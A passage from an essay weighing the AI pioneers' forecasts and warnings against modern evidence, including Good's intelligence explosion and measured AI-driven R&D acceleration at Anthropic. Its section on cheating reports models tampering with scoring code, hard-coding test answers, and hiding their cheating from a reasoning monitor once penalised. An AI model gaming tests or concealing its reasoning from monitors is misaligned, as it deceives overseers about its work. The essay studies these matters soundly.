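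On a strict reading, then, Turing's forecast came true about a quarter of a century late. His storage estimate was further off. He allowed 10⁹ bits, about 125 megabytes. LLaMa has 405 billion adjustable numbers, and storing them at eight bits each takes more than 3,000 times as much. A smaller machine might manage the game, but the gap suggests that he underestimated how much a machine would need to know to hold a conversation.

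### What researchers found when they checked old forecasts

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, working for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collected 257 predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 included a date for human-level machines. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) concluded in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* that the dates were little better than guesses. Among dates up to 2100, the experts' predictions had a standard deviation of 26 years and the amateurs' 27. Over a third of the forecasters put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, whatever year they were writing in. The researchers found no support for the popular theory that people predict it will arrive just in time to save them from death.

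They weren't surprised that experts did so badly, because experts tend to judge well when they repeat a task and soon find out whether they were right, and someone predicting a machine that doesn't exist has neither advantage. They also distinguished work that needs only effort from work that needs a new idea. A manager can estimate how long a building will take, but nobody can say when a mathematician will prove a famous conjecture. If thinking machines needed new ideas, even someone who understood the problem well would have struggled to predict the year.

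Armstrong and colleagues examined the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, whose organisers thought a chosen group could make significant progress on language, abstraction or self-improvement in one summer. The plan was careful and came from some of the best-qualified people in the field, but it was badly wrong. Ten years later the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider, correctly predicted that the optimism of the time would fade, but he also wrongly implied that digital computers could make no direct progress towards intelligence. A reader in 1965 would have had good reason to trust the experts over Dreyfus, and would have been misled.

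Muehlhauser read the histories more charitably. He found real overconfidence among some early researchers between 1956 and about 1973, but also found that later accounts often exaggerated it. Minsky did write in 1967 that the problem of artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist and computer scientist, had been more careful in 1960. He cited an Air Force study's estimate that machines alone would not do much thinking of military value until 1980, which left about fifteen years in which people and computers would work as partners. Licklider added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

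Muehlhauser also found that about 70 percent of the dated forecasts in the collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists in the 1990s, and people whom one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Members of a small circle share opinions, so the 95 forecasts provide much less evidence than 95 independent ones would. Similarly, four pioneers who copied their worries from one another would provide only as much evidence as one.

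Grace challenged the idea that everyone in the early days was too optimistic. The median answer in Michie's poll was fifty years, longer than the thirty to forty years typical of later surveys. In 2015 she could point out that almost three-quarters of the answers hadn't yet turned out wrong. Her defence is weaker now, because the fifty years ended in 2022 and about three-fifths of the respondents have turned out to be wrong. The respondents as a group were still much more cautious than Good or Simon, and the 42 percent who expected to wait more than fifty years can't have been too optimistic.

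### When, whether, and what would follow

Good made three kinds of claim about the ultraintelligent machine. He said when people would build it (probably by 2000), that people could build it at all, and what would happen if they did (an intelligence explosion, safe only if the machine was docile). A missed date is direct evidence against the first claim. To see how it bears on the others, we can split up the chance that people lose control of such a machine by a given year:

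P(control lost by that year) ≈ P(machine exists by that year) × P(control lost | machine exists)

Good's failed forecast counts against his estimate that an ultraintelligent machine would probably be built in the twentieth century. By itself, it isn't evidence about whether such a machine would be dangerous. An engineer who wrongly predicts that a dam will be finished by spring may still be right that the village below would flood if it burst.

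Good's machine has still not arrived, and each decade without it is some evidence that building it is very hard or impossible. That evidence was worth taking seriously in 1990, but two of the founders' forecasts have come true since. Simon was thirty years late about chess, and Turing was about twenty-five years late about conversation. Both were still closer to the truth than anyone who thought machines would never do these things.

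Sceptics have a good reply to the third claim. The founders missed their dates because they didn't understand how hard intelligence is, and the same lack of understanding could make them poor guides to how an intelligent machine would behave.

The objection that failed timelines discredit the pioneers' worries applies to Good. In 1962 he wrote that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought one could then probably reach a baby's intelligence at many times the expense, and a baby Newton's for a "small percentage" more, and that this machine could design a better one. His predicted date of 1978 was wrong because he thought these steps were easy. His intelligence explosion also requires each improvement to be easy enough for the last machine to find, so the failed date is a reason to trust him less about how fast the explosion would go.

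Chess gives the sceptic an even better example, because the founders made a conditional prediction about it that we can now check. Muehlhauser quotes Edward Feigenbaum, an early AI researcher, and the writer Pamela McCorduck, who say the young AI scientists of the 1950s and 60s believed that if people got to the essence of great chess playing, they would have reached the core of human intellect. People did build machines that beat every human at chess, though later than the founders expected, and those machines could do nothing else, so the conditional prediction was wrong too.

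The objection mostly doesn't apply to Wiener's warning about fast machines with badly described goals, because that warning doesn't depend on how hard intelligence is or when it will arrive. It applies more to Turing, who thought that machine thinking, once begun, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". His "soon" depends on the same sense of difficulty that misled him about storage. His expectation that much cleverer machines would end up in control doesn't depend on how quickly they arrive, but it rests mostly on his judgement, which the sceptic is questioning.

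How much a pioneer's missed date should weaken our trust in their worries depends on how closely skill at predicting dates goes with skill at judging danger. Suppose, using invented figures, that a reader thinks a pioneer is equally likely to be a good or a poor judge of machines. Good judges miss their dates half the time and poor judges 90 percent of the time. Good judges worry 60 percent of the time if the danger is real and 20 percent if it isn't, while poor judges worry 40 percent of the time either way.

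Before anyone checks the founder's dates, his worry has a likelihood ratio of 1.67, which raises a 10 percent estimate of the danger to 16 percent. One missed date lowers the chance that he is a good judge from 50 to 36 percent, which reduces the ratio to 1.43 and the estimate to 14 percent. Four independent misses would reduce the estimate to 11 percent, leaving his worry with almost no weight as evidence. Good missed four dates, but they weren't independent because he was revising his opinion about one machine, so the right figure for him is between 11 and 14 percent. If skill at predicting dates were unrelated to skill at foreseeing consequences, the estimate would stay at 16 percent however many dates the founder missed.

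Armstrong and colleagues treat conditional predictions as a separate type, and they assess one without relying on anyone's record with dates. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in 2008 that a machine built only to play chess well might still come to protect itself and gather resources, because both would help it win. Armstrong and colleagues found that his paper strongly supported the weaker claim that such a machine could develop these drives, but thought he needed further assumptions to show that it very probably would. The founders' conditionals can be sorted in the same way. One plausible route is enough to support the claim that machines might escape our control, but Turing's claim that "we should have to expect" it needs some reason to think other outcomes unlikely.

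### Did the worried founders miss by the most?

Among Turing, Simon and Samuel, the worried pioneer had the best forecasting record, by a rough measure that divides the time a development took by the time the forecaster allowed. Turing, who was worried, allowed 50 years for his forecast and it took about 75, or one and a half times as long. Simon, an enthusiast, allowed 10 years for chess and it took 40, or four times as long. Samuel, who told people not to fear machines, predicted that businessmen would be able to talk to a computer, which took about three times as long as he expected. He was too hopeful about conversation even though, in the same article, he put the chance of building a reasonable copy of the brain at about the chance that every American would have a heart attack on the same night.

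McCarthy's prediction may have been the worst miss of all. According to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who was writing a quarter of a century later, McCarthy started his project at Stanford in 1963 hoping to have a fully intelligent machine within ten years, which Moravec thought had seemed plausible at the time. If Moravec's account is accurate, McCarthy had made a bold prediction himself before he told the Serbelloni meeting that it was "too early to speculate."

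Among the worried pioneers, Good was as wrong about timing as Simon. In 1962 he allowed 16 years for the machine, and 64 have passed. But he was hopeful then and expected the United Nations to look after it. He wrote his darkest statement, the 1998 note about extinction, after two of his four dates had failed. There he based his expectation that machines would take over on international competition, not on a timetable. Wiener set no date for machines that could outthink people and said in 1964 that it would take a long time, "if ever".

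These are only a handful of men, and the comparison favours whoever chose an easier target. It is still enough to reject the idea that the worried founders were bad forecasters and the calm ones were good. The poll can't settle the matter, because Michie reported the answers about takeover only as rough proportions, which don't show whether the people who feared takeover also expected the machines soonest.

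### How far a track record should count

A list of someone's failed predictions is selective, just as a page of worried quotations is. Critics have listed Eliezer Yudkowsky's early misjudgements, including mistaken forecasts about nanotechnology, as a reason to defer to him less on AI. His defenders reply that anyone who breaks new ground has a mixed record, and that people who never make large claims look reliable only because they have nothing to get wrong. Both sides have a point, since someone who is early to an idea may have seen further than others or may have believed it before there was enough evidence. Yudkowsky's record is a reason to distrust his probabilities, but a much weaker reason to dismiss his ideas without examining them.

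In 1977 McCarthy told a journalist that success would take "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", and that he expected it in five to 500 years. This was probably the most honest forecast any of the founders made, but it adds nothing to his record because it will fit almost any outcome. Ranking the founders by their missed forecasts would still reward him for it.

Scoring a forecaster on a full set of predictions is fairer than judging them by their best-known misses. Armstrong and colleagues split the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them in random order. The volunteers rated 42 percent true or weakly true, whereas Kurzweil's own review had credited him with 102 out of 108. Nobody seems to have done the same for everything that Turing, Wiener, Samuel and Simon predicted, so people still judge their records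 by the misses that became famous for being so wrong.

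## Does it matter that the pioneers never saw modern AI systems?

When Wiener warned in 1960 about machines that learn, his best example was a program that played checkers. Turing's computer at Manchester ran on valves, the glass tubes that engineers used before transistors. People now worry about neural networks, which consist of billions of numbers that a training process adjusts little by little to improve the output. None of the three men lived to see a neural network hold a conversation. A sceptic can excuse all their wrong predictions about timing and still object that they knew nothing about the machines they were discussing.

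The pioneers never saw modern AI systems, which is a strong objection to relying on their opinions, since an opinion is worth no more than the knowledge behind it. The objection is weaker against their arguments, because Wiener and Good each reasoned from a few assumptions about what a machine would be like, and anyone can now check whether current machines fit those assumptions.

### What they had to go on

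The checkers program that Wiener described came from IBM. The simplest kind of game-playing machine scores each possible move by adding up factors such as pieces gained and freedom of movement, each with a fixed weight, and plays the move with the highest score. A learning machine also stops now and then to review past games, works out which weights would best have separated the wins from the losses, and adopts them. After 10 to 20 hours of this, the IBM program could beat the person who had programmed it.

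The checkers program Wiener considered learned by adjusting weights to get better results, as neural networks do today on a far larger scale. But people had picked the handful of factors it weighed, whereas nobody decides in advance what most of the billions of numbers in a modern network stand for.

Good came closer to describing modern AI systems. In his 1962 essay, he suspected that clever programming might not be enough, and that builders might need "random-looking" networks with a structure more like the brain's. They would train such a machine much as parents train a baby, by demonstration and positive and negative reinforcement, and later by talking to it. He also thought that people would be able to program computers in ordinary typed language if and only if machine translation became nearly perfect, and the two abilities did arrive in the same systems.

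Good described a disappointing outcome that some critics would accept as a description of a chatbot. The machines might have only a "modicum of intelligence combined with an immense store" of memory. They would translate languages and write poetry at great speed, but most of it would seem uninspired compared with the work of gifted people. Good thought machines would probably get past this level.

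R. A. Fairthorne, one of Good's correspondents, had already raised the sceptic's point. He warned Good that experiments on artificial neural networks might be very misleading if the networks were too small, just as a scale model in engineering can behave differently from the full-sized machine. Good printed the warning in his notes. It applies to reassuring results as much as alarming ones, because a harmless small network is little evidence that a large one would be harmless.

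### Wiener's argument and what it assumes

In 1960, Wiener attacked the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. Many concluded from this belief that people could always step in and change a machine's course. Arthur Samuel, who wrote IBM's checkers program, disputed Wiener's conclusions in print the same year. Each of the three steps in Wiener's reasoning depends on its own assumption about the machine.

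**Learning machines find strategies that their makers did not foresee.** Wiener thought the checkers program had already escaped "the completely effective control" of its maker, because its tactics and even its weights could surprise him. This step assumes only that the machine changes its policy based on results and that nobody follows every change.

**They act faster than people can intervene.** Wiener granted that people can probably understand any machine eventually, but they may do so long after it has finished the job. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he can't feel where his limbs are. A working off switch is little use to an operator who doesn't know when to press it. This step assumes that nothing else monitors the machine at its own speed.

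**Machines pursue the goal as stated.** Wiener called people and machines "essentially foreign to each other", so he expected people to leave something out when they stated a machine's purpose. He assumed the machine could learn what they meant only from that statement.

Wiener also made an argument that doesn't depend on speed. He wrote that slave owners want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together, and that many clever Greek slaves must have ended up dominating their Roman masters. This comparison is weaker than the rest of the article, because a slave has interests of his own before anyone enslaves him, whereas a machine might have only the interests that its training produced.

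### Cheating on the test

Wiener's bottle factory now has a counterpart that AI researchers call reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its training signal or test without doing what its designers wanted. In June 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI's model o3 cheated in about 30 percent of its attempts at a set of automatically scored research-engineering tasks, for example by tampering with the scoring code or finding the answer that the scorer would check against. On another set of software tasks it cheated less than 1 percent of the time. A likely reason is that the model could read the scoring program on the first set.

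Developers have reported the same thing in their system cards, which describe a new model's tests and risks. Anthropic's card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, described the model sometimes writing code that returned the expected answers to particular tests instead of solving the general problem. Three months later, the card for the Claude 4 models reported about two-thirds less of this behavior on Anthropic's own evaluations.

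These cases fit Wiener's first and third steps well. Nobody told the models to cheat, and cheating served the goal as the scorer measured it. But the cases don't show that such behaviour ends in disaster, because they were tests, and people found the cheating by reading the records afterwards. The danger Wiener described requires an action that nobody can undo. The improvement between Anthropic's two cards also suggests that developers can reduce the problem, at least where they know what to look for.

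When METR asked o3 ten times whether this kind of cheating was what the user wanted, it answered no every time. This doesn't fit Wiener's account, in which the trouble comes from telling the machine too little about our purpose. The model could state the purpose correctly and still pursued the score, so a fuller description of the task might not have helped.

Wiener's claim about unforeseen strategies now has support from AI developers. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by the company's chief scientist, explains that developers train a model to predict text rather than building in most of its abilities one by one. They track its progress with a score for how well it predicts the next fragment of a word, where lower is better. The score was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, and about 0.91 for GPT-4, which could reason usefully step by step. It is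 now below 0.8, and the newest models are far better at hacking and mathematics. The chief scientist stresses that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which score.

Wiener's assumptions about speed have aged worst. Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* that by August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any moment on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. No group of people could follow them all, but an automatic monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, usually within seconds. That month, it made more than a billion decisions and blocked about one action in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. Another system reviews the agents' work later and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which roughly 50 reach a person.

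A monitor now watches at the machine's own speed, so people's slowness is no longer enough to establish Wiener's second step. The step still holds for anything the monitor fails to recognise as dangerous. We can't work out from the number of blocked actions how many bad ones got through, and the figures come from the company itself.

### Good's argument and the step it skips

Good's claim that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design a better machine is sound, since people would have designed the first one. But he added that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that needs further support, because even a long series of improvements needn't amount to an explosion. Whether it does depends on how large each gain is compared with the one before.

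Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first machine improves its successor by 10 points on some scale of ability, and that each later gain is a fixed multiple of the last:

| Each gain compared with the last | Tenth gain | Total after ten gains | Total if it went on for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as big | 0.02 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 times as big | 3.9 | 65 | 100 |
| The same size | 10 | 100 | No limit |
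| 1.2 times as big | 52 | 260 | No limit |

Machines design better machines in every row of the table, including the one where progress has nearly stopped by the tenth gain. To get an explosion, Good also needed to show that the machines get better at finding improvements at least as fast as improvements get harder to find. The gains could come at shorter and shorter intervals, but that too depends on the work not getting too hard.

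In a note to the 1962 essay, Good wondered, without any data, whether a brain above a certain size would run into organisational problems it couldn't overcome, as businesses and countries can, and then suggested other explanations for why human brains aren't larger. An editor of the same volume, also without data, added in brackets that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to solve them.

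### Is there a feedback loop now?

Good pictured a machine that had passed people at everything before it began to improve itself. The evidence from 2026 concerns systems he didn't discuss, which fall short of people in some respects but already help build their successors.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research its Claude models do, on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude does at least large chunks under close direction in more than 90 percent of the work, and none of the work is fully autonomous. The company built the index from internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Business Today's *Anthropic says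 Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledged that there is no standard method for this and that using AI to evaluate work done by AI carries a risk.

However, a company could hand over a quarter of its research to machines and progress no faster. The best public evidence about speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its researchers spent 11 weeks studying internal test scores, computing budgets and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. thezvi quotes the main results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models on a combined index of many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast,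 though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised it.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power hadn't caused the acceleration, and tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of it. If so, the company would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the headline figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

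Progress has sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that the best score on its index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024. That was roughly when developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. A good idea from human researchers can evidently produce a jump almost as large as the one at Anthropic, so a doubling alone doesn't show that Good's mechanism is at work. METR's case depends on attributing the increase to AI, and METR thought that other causes had played a large part in late 2025.

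METR's results also don't show which row of the table we are in. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an 80,000 Hours piece about recursive self-improvement, describes a line of test scores that became about twice as steep around October 2025. In an explosion, the line would have to keep getting steeper. Estimates of the speed-up rose during the autumn, from at least 1.5 times in one Anthropic system card to about 1.7 in another and 1.9 in METR's work. But METR's margin of error covers all three figures, and its estimate included unreleased models.

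The most informative measurement would be how much research speeds up when researchers become more productive. Anthropic employees who used its best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, while progress had only doubled. If these figures are accurate, most of the extra productivity does not translate into faster progress on the models.

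Few people would take it at face value. In its May review of an earlier risk report, METR (2026) had complained that Anthropic's staff survey was little evidence of the level of risk, partly because people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. METR also thought the company had overlooked the chance of a large speed-up before full automation, which Good's definition also omits.

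Experts disagree widely about how much productivity must rise to double the pace of progress. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research criticised Anthropic's estimate that this would take a roughly 40-fold gain, about ten times the gain it then observed. He guessed that speeding up each worker about 5 times would be enough, and he thought another forecasting group's model would imply about 8. An explosion is much easier to reach if the figure is 5 than if it is 40.

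Within three months, Anthropic changed its position on whether it had met a threshold in its safety policy, which is AI assistance that doubles the pace of progress. In August it did not think its models had reached the threshold. METR reviewed that assessment in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November the company told investors it had now met the threshold. It based this on what it expected of future models. A day earlier, it had written that it didn't think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

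AI progress could also slow for several reasons. At Anthropic, human code review has become the new bottleneck, according to The Decoder, and the company has considered that progress might level off or run short of chips and energy, though it thinks this unlikely. METR saw no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, and its view had changed several times during the work. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had concluded in January that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or to rule out in advance.

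Good was right that machines would help to design better machines, and there is now much better evidence for this than his argument from a definition. He was not justified in saying that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, which remains unproven sixty years later.

### What neither man foresaw

Wiener and Good expected machines to learn from games, rewards and instruction. They didn't expect training to begin with a machine reading a large part of everything people have written. This weakens Wiener's picture of a literal-minded genie. A current chatbot told to make as many bottles as possible would very probably mention that the owner also needs to sell them, because it has learned from many examples what people usually mean. But the evidence from o3 shows that a system can know what people want and do something else. OpenAI's chief scientist has called the product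 of this first stage of training "an alien mind", and the company shapes its behaviour only afterwards, partly with rewards of the kind that models learn to exploit.

Modern AI systems learn from human writing that almost certainly includes Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* and the many articles that quote Turing on machines taking control. If a chatbot says that machines will take over, it may be repeating Butler, as sceptics suspect Turing of doing, so nobody should treat its remark as a report of its own plans.

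Commercial competition strengthens the worry. Good imagined an American machine and a Russian one that would agree to merge, and by 1998 he feared rivalry between countries. Wiener understood business, but the bottle manufacturer in his example was a customer buying a machine. Neither described private companies racing one another to build the most capable system. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, while METR was finding that his own company had roughly doubled its pace.

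Competition also leads companies to withhold evidence. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the company's redactions to METR's report, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His second reason is serious, since publishing the details could speed up everyone. Still, Wiener wanted people to take the time to make sure of a machine's purpose, and competition leaves companies less time to do that.

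Of the differences between modern AI and the machines the pioneers imagined, the ability to inspect modern systems most favours the optimists. Wiener thought that human understanding would lag behind the machine. Researchers can now read the step-by-step reasoning that many models write out before they act, and have begun to trace some of what happens inside the network. In March 2025 OpenAI researchers reported that an automatic monitor that read a model's reasoning caught reward hacking much better than one that saw only its actions. When they penalised the model for thoughts of cheating, it kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. Inspection therefore weakens Wiener's argument, provided that developers don't train away the signs they are looking for. A company under pressure to fix bad behaviour quickly may be tempted to do so.

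### Witnesses who have seen the machines

If the early pioneers' worries count for less because they never saw a modern AI system, we can ask people who have. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the work on neural networks that today's AI depends on. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and in December 2024 he told the BBC there was a 10 to 20 percent chance that it would cause human extinction within thirty years. Bengio now works mostly on AI safety. LeCun dismissed talk of a threat to humanity as "complete B.S." in a 2024 interview with the *Wall Street Journal*.

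All of these men understand neural networks. They have seen the same systems and know one another's arguments, yet they still disagree, so ignorance of modern AI can't be the main reason Turing and Samuel disagreed either. LeCun is calm partly because he thinks systems trained mainly on text will never reach human-level intelligence. That view is about what the machines can become, and someone could share it and still fear a different design. He also thinks engineers will be able to build in suitable goals and limits, which does answer Wiener directly.

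A survey is more useful than a tally of a few individuals' views. In the autumn of 2023 Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. On one question, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was 5 percent. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome that bad. Only about 15 percent of those invited replied, and worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. In Michie's 1972 poll, about half of those who answered wouldn't call the risk of takeover negligible. The questions are too different to show a trend, but in both years a large share of respondents took the danger seriously, and many others didn't.

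Most of those researchers had never seen from the inside how a leading AI company develops its systems. METR's staff have, and what they found surprised them. According to thezvi, the team hadn't anticipated a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A finding that goes against what the observer expected is better evidence than one that confirms it, because the observer can't have simply seen what he was looking for. But thezvi also holds the surprise against them, since people who were so wrong about this year may be wrong about the next.

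The public has to take much of this on trust. METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative. Readers can follow Good's whole argument and find the gap in it, so his reputation hardly matters. For METR's estimate that AI accounts for 80 percent of the speed-up, they have the conclusion without most of the reasons, so they have to rely on the researchers' reputation. Anthropic, which controlled the redactions, was also preparing to sell shares, and investors might welcome news of rapid progress. But McCandlish also drew attention to METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own.

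The pioneers' worries are no longer useful evidence about how AI systems behave, because researchers can now observe the systems directly. Someone who has read METR's findings on reward hacking learns nothing more about o3 from hearing that Turing expected machines to take control. Today's researchers are also better placed to judge whether people will lose control of much more capable systems, but they are still forecasting, because nobody has observed that yet.

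The two groups' views also aren't independent. Stuart Russell, one of today's best-known worried researchers, credits Wiener with stating the problem, and many others have read Good, or at least his famous paragraph. When a living expert took the worry from the pioneers and then checked it against modern systems, only the checking is new evidence. But Wiener can't have shaped his argument to fit modern results, because he described machines that would satisfy the letter of a goal and miss its point more than half a century before METR found o3 doing it.

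## Are the pioneers who dismissed machine autonomy better witnesses?

Sceptics can also quote pioneers. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that a computing machine originates nothing, and Douglas Hartree, Arthur Samuel and John McCarthy offered similar reassurance between 1946 and 1981. These four should face the same questions as the worried pioneers about where they got their ideas, who picked their quotations, how their forecasts fared and which machines they had seen. *Mocking AI Panic* also places Turing on the calm side, but that reading of him is doubtful.

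### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

Lovelace was an English mathematician who wrote notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that it had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". People usually remember this as the claim that a machine can do *only* what we know how to order it to do, and Turing added the "only" when he returned to the remark. Her wording is milder, since it concerns one machine and describes what that machine can do as well as what it can't.

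Turing replied in his 1950 paper that Lovelace had no evidence the engine could learn, but that this didn't show it couldn't. Babbage's Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed, and the right program, it could imitate any other machine that works in separate steps. If any such machine can think for itself, the Analytical Engine could too.

He then took up a variant of the objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise. Machines often surprised him, he wrote, mainly because he had been hasty in working out what to expect. He thought the objection came from assuming that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once. A programmer can know every instruction in a program and still not know what it will do.

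*Can I say, now machines can think?* applied the dispute to generative AI in 2023. It describes an image generator that drew a 14th-century girl working on a desktop, and concludes that the machine can make a few decisions independently and surprise its users. This is weak evidence because, as the paper concedes, surprise depends on what the user expected.

Turing's better reply to Lovelace was about machines that learn. He wrote that in ordinary computing the programmer tries to keep a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment, while the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". Lovelace's remark assumes that people know what they are ordering a machine to do, which would not hold for the learning machines Turing proposed.

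### Hartree's two messages

Hartree, a British mathematical physicist and early authority on computing machines, wrote to *The Times* on 7 November 1946 to calm talk of "electronic brains". Newspapers were then reporting a speech by Admiral Mountbatten on the subject. Press' *An “Electronic Brain”* (1946), a New Zealand newspaper report, quotes Mountbatten on a "revolution of the mind" and mentions a machine that could play chess.

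Hartree and Turing went on disagreeing for years, and both spoke in the same BBC radio series in 1951, according to Jones's *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*. According to Gonçalves's *Lady Lovelace's Objection*, Hartree stressed the computer's speed and its uses in physics, logistics, energy and warfare, and cited Lovelace to play down Turing's talk of machines competing with people intellectually. Gonçalves connects their positions to their views of postwar Britain. One theme of the dispute was whether a fashion for decrying "human reason" led "straight to Nazism".

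Hartree was more careful in print. Turing quotes him as writing in 1949 that Lovelace's remark did not rule out electronic equipment that would "think for itself", or that could learn from something like a conditioned reflex. Hartree called it "a stimulating and exciting question" whether this was possible, and said only that the machines of Lovelace's time did not seem to have this property. Turing wrote that he was in "thorough agreement". A sceptic can therefore cite Hartree against the newspapers of 1946, but not against the idea that a later machine might learn.

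### Samuel from 1960 to 1981

Samuel wrote the checkers program that was Wiener's best example of a learning machine, so he knew the evidence better than Wiener did when he replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the core of his reply. Samuel argued that a machine "does not possess a will" and that, unless it malfunctions, it puts out only what people have put in. He held that its apparent intentions are either the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions derived from these, following rules specified by the programmer".

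Samuel wrote that anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people's actions are "as mechanical as the machine's". He seems to have meant the second option to sound absurd, but other founders held something close to it. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024) prints a letter from about June 1951 in which Turing told the computer scientist Beatrice Worsley that any attempt to draw a sharp line between machine and brain would fail. He thought the difference "largely a quantitative matter". Allen Newell and Herbert Simon argued in the 1964 *Fortune* article that people are no more or less determinate than computers. Samuel's dilemma gives people with such views no reason to change their minds.

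By 1964, according to Burck, Samuel expected people to write programs that modified their own rules, then programs that modified the way they modified rules. He also expected one machine to program another, and even to design and build a more powerful one. That last step is the central step of Good's argument, and Samuel accepted it before Good's paper was in print. But he disagreed about the consequence. He argued that a machine could do none of this until somebody had shown it how, and that to show it people would have to understand still more, so man, as the originator, would "necessarily be on top".

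Samuel's own program seems to be a counterexample, since it consistently beat him. He answered that it won through memory, accuracy and speed, using a detailed but unimaginative analysis that would have taken a person years. He understood how it won even though he couldn't match it, so his conclusion depends on people understanding a machine's method rather than outperforming it.

He admitted one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acts independently of its makers. Burck meant networks whose connections grow stronger after successful responses, such as the Perceptron, which the Cornell psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had built to recognise letters and numbers. Samuel thought success in copying the brain was very unlikely, and compared the odds to those of heart attacks striking nationwide in one night. He said the odds would improve only as people came to understand thinking,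 and that their control over the machine would grow with that understanding.

Nobody has copied the brain's wiring, so in a literal sense Samuel's odds have been right so far. But today's systems, which descend from networks like Rosenblatt's, became fluent without such a copy. The same article shows how loosely people reasoned about this. It estimates that duplicating the brain at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection would cost more than $1 quintillion. With the article's own figures of 10 billion cells and an average of 100 connections each, the total would be about $10 billion. Even with 10,000 connections per cell, it would be $1 trillion, a millionth of the estimate.

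In March 1981, Samuel sent the mathematician P. R. Masani comments on Wiener's calm 1952 paper. He accused Wiener of having, in his later years, "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He wrote that Wiener had not lived to see that his fears were "largely unjustified" and that the computer would contribute greatly to human progress.

Samuel's reasoning there has a gap. He explained that Wiener had been complacent in 1952 because Wiener thought the computer would always be severely limited compared with the brain. But he also pointed out that new chips had narrowed the difference and that computers had taken over information work Wiener thought beyond them. These changes weakened Wiener's reason for calm, yet Samuel declared the conclusion "still valid" and gave no other reason for it. In what appears to be an earlier draft, Samuel wrote that these developments would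 have greatly increased Wiener's obsession, but he left that sentence out of the version headed with his name.

Samuel had evidence about some of Wiener's fears. Automatic factories had come slowly, and growing demand had protected office jobs. His verdict of "largely unjustified" is fair for two decades of payroll computers. But he had no evidence about a fast learning machine with a badly described goal, because in 1981 hardly anyone had such a machine outside games and laboratories.

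### McCarthy's letter of April 1972

McCarthy is the most useful witness for a sceptic, because he expected very capable machines and was calm about them anyway. On 21 April 1972 he wrote to Donald Michie about the position he would take at the Serbelloni conference. He thought it was probably possible to make programs more intelligent than people in every way, though it might take five years or five hundred. He also expected that once a machine was as intelligent as a person, the next generation of computer would make it much more intelligent.

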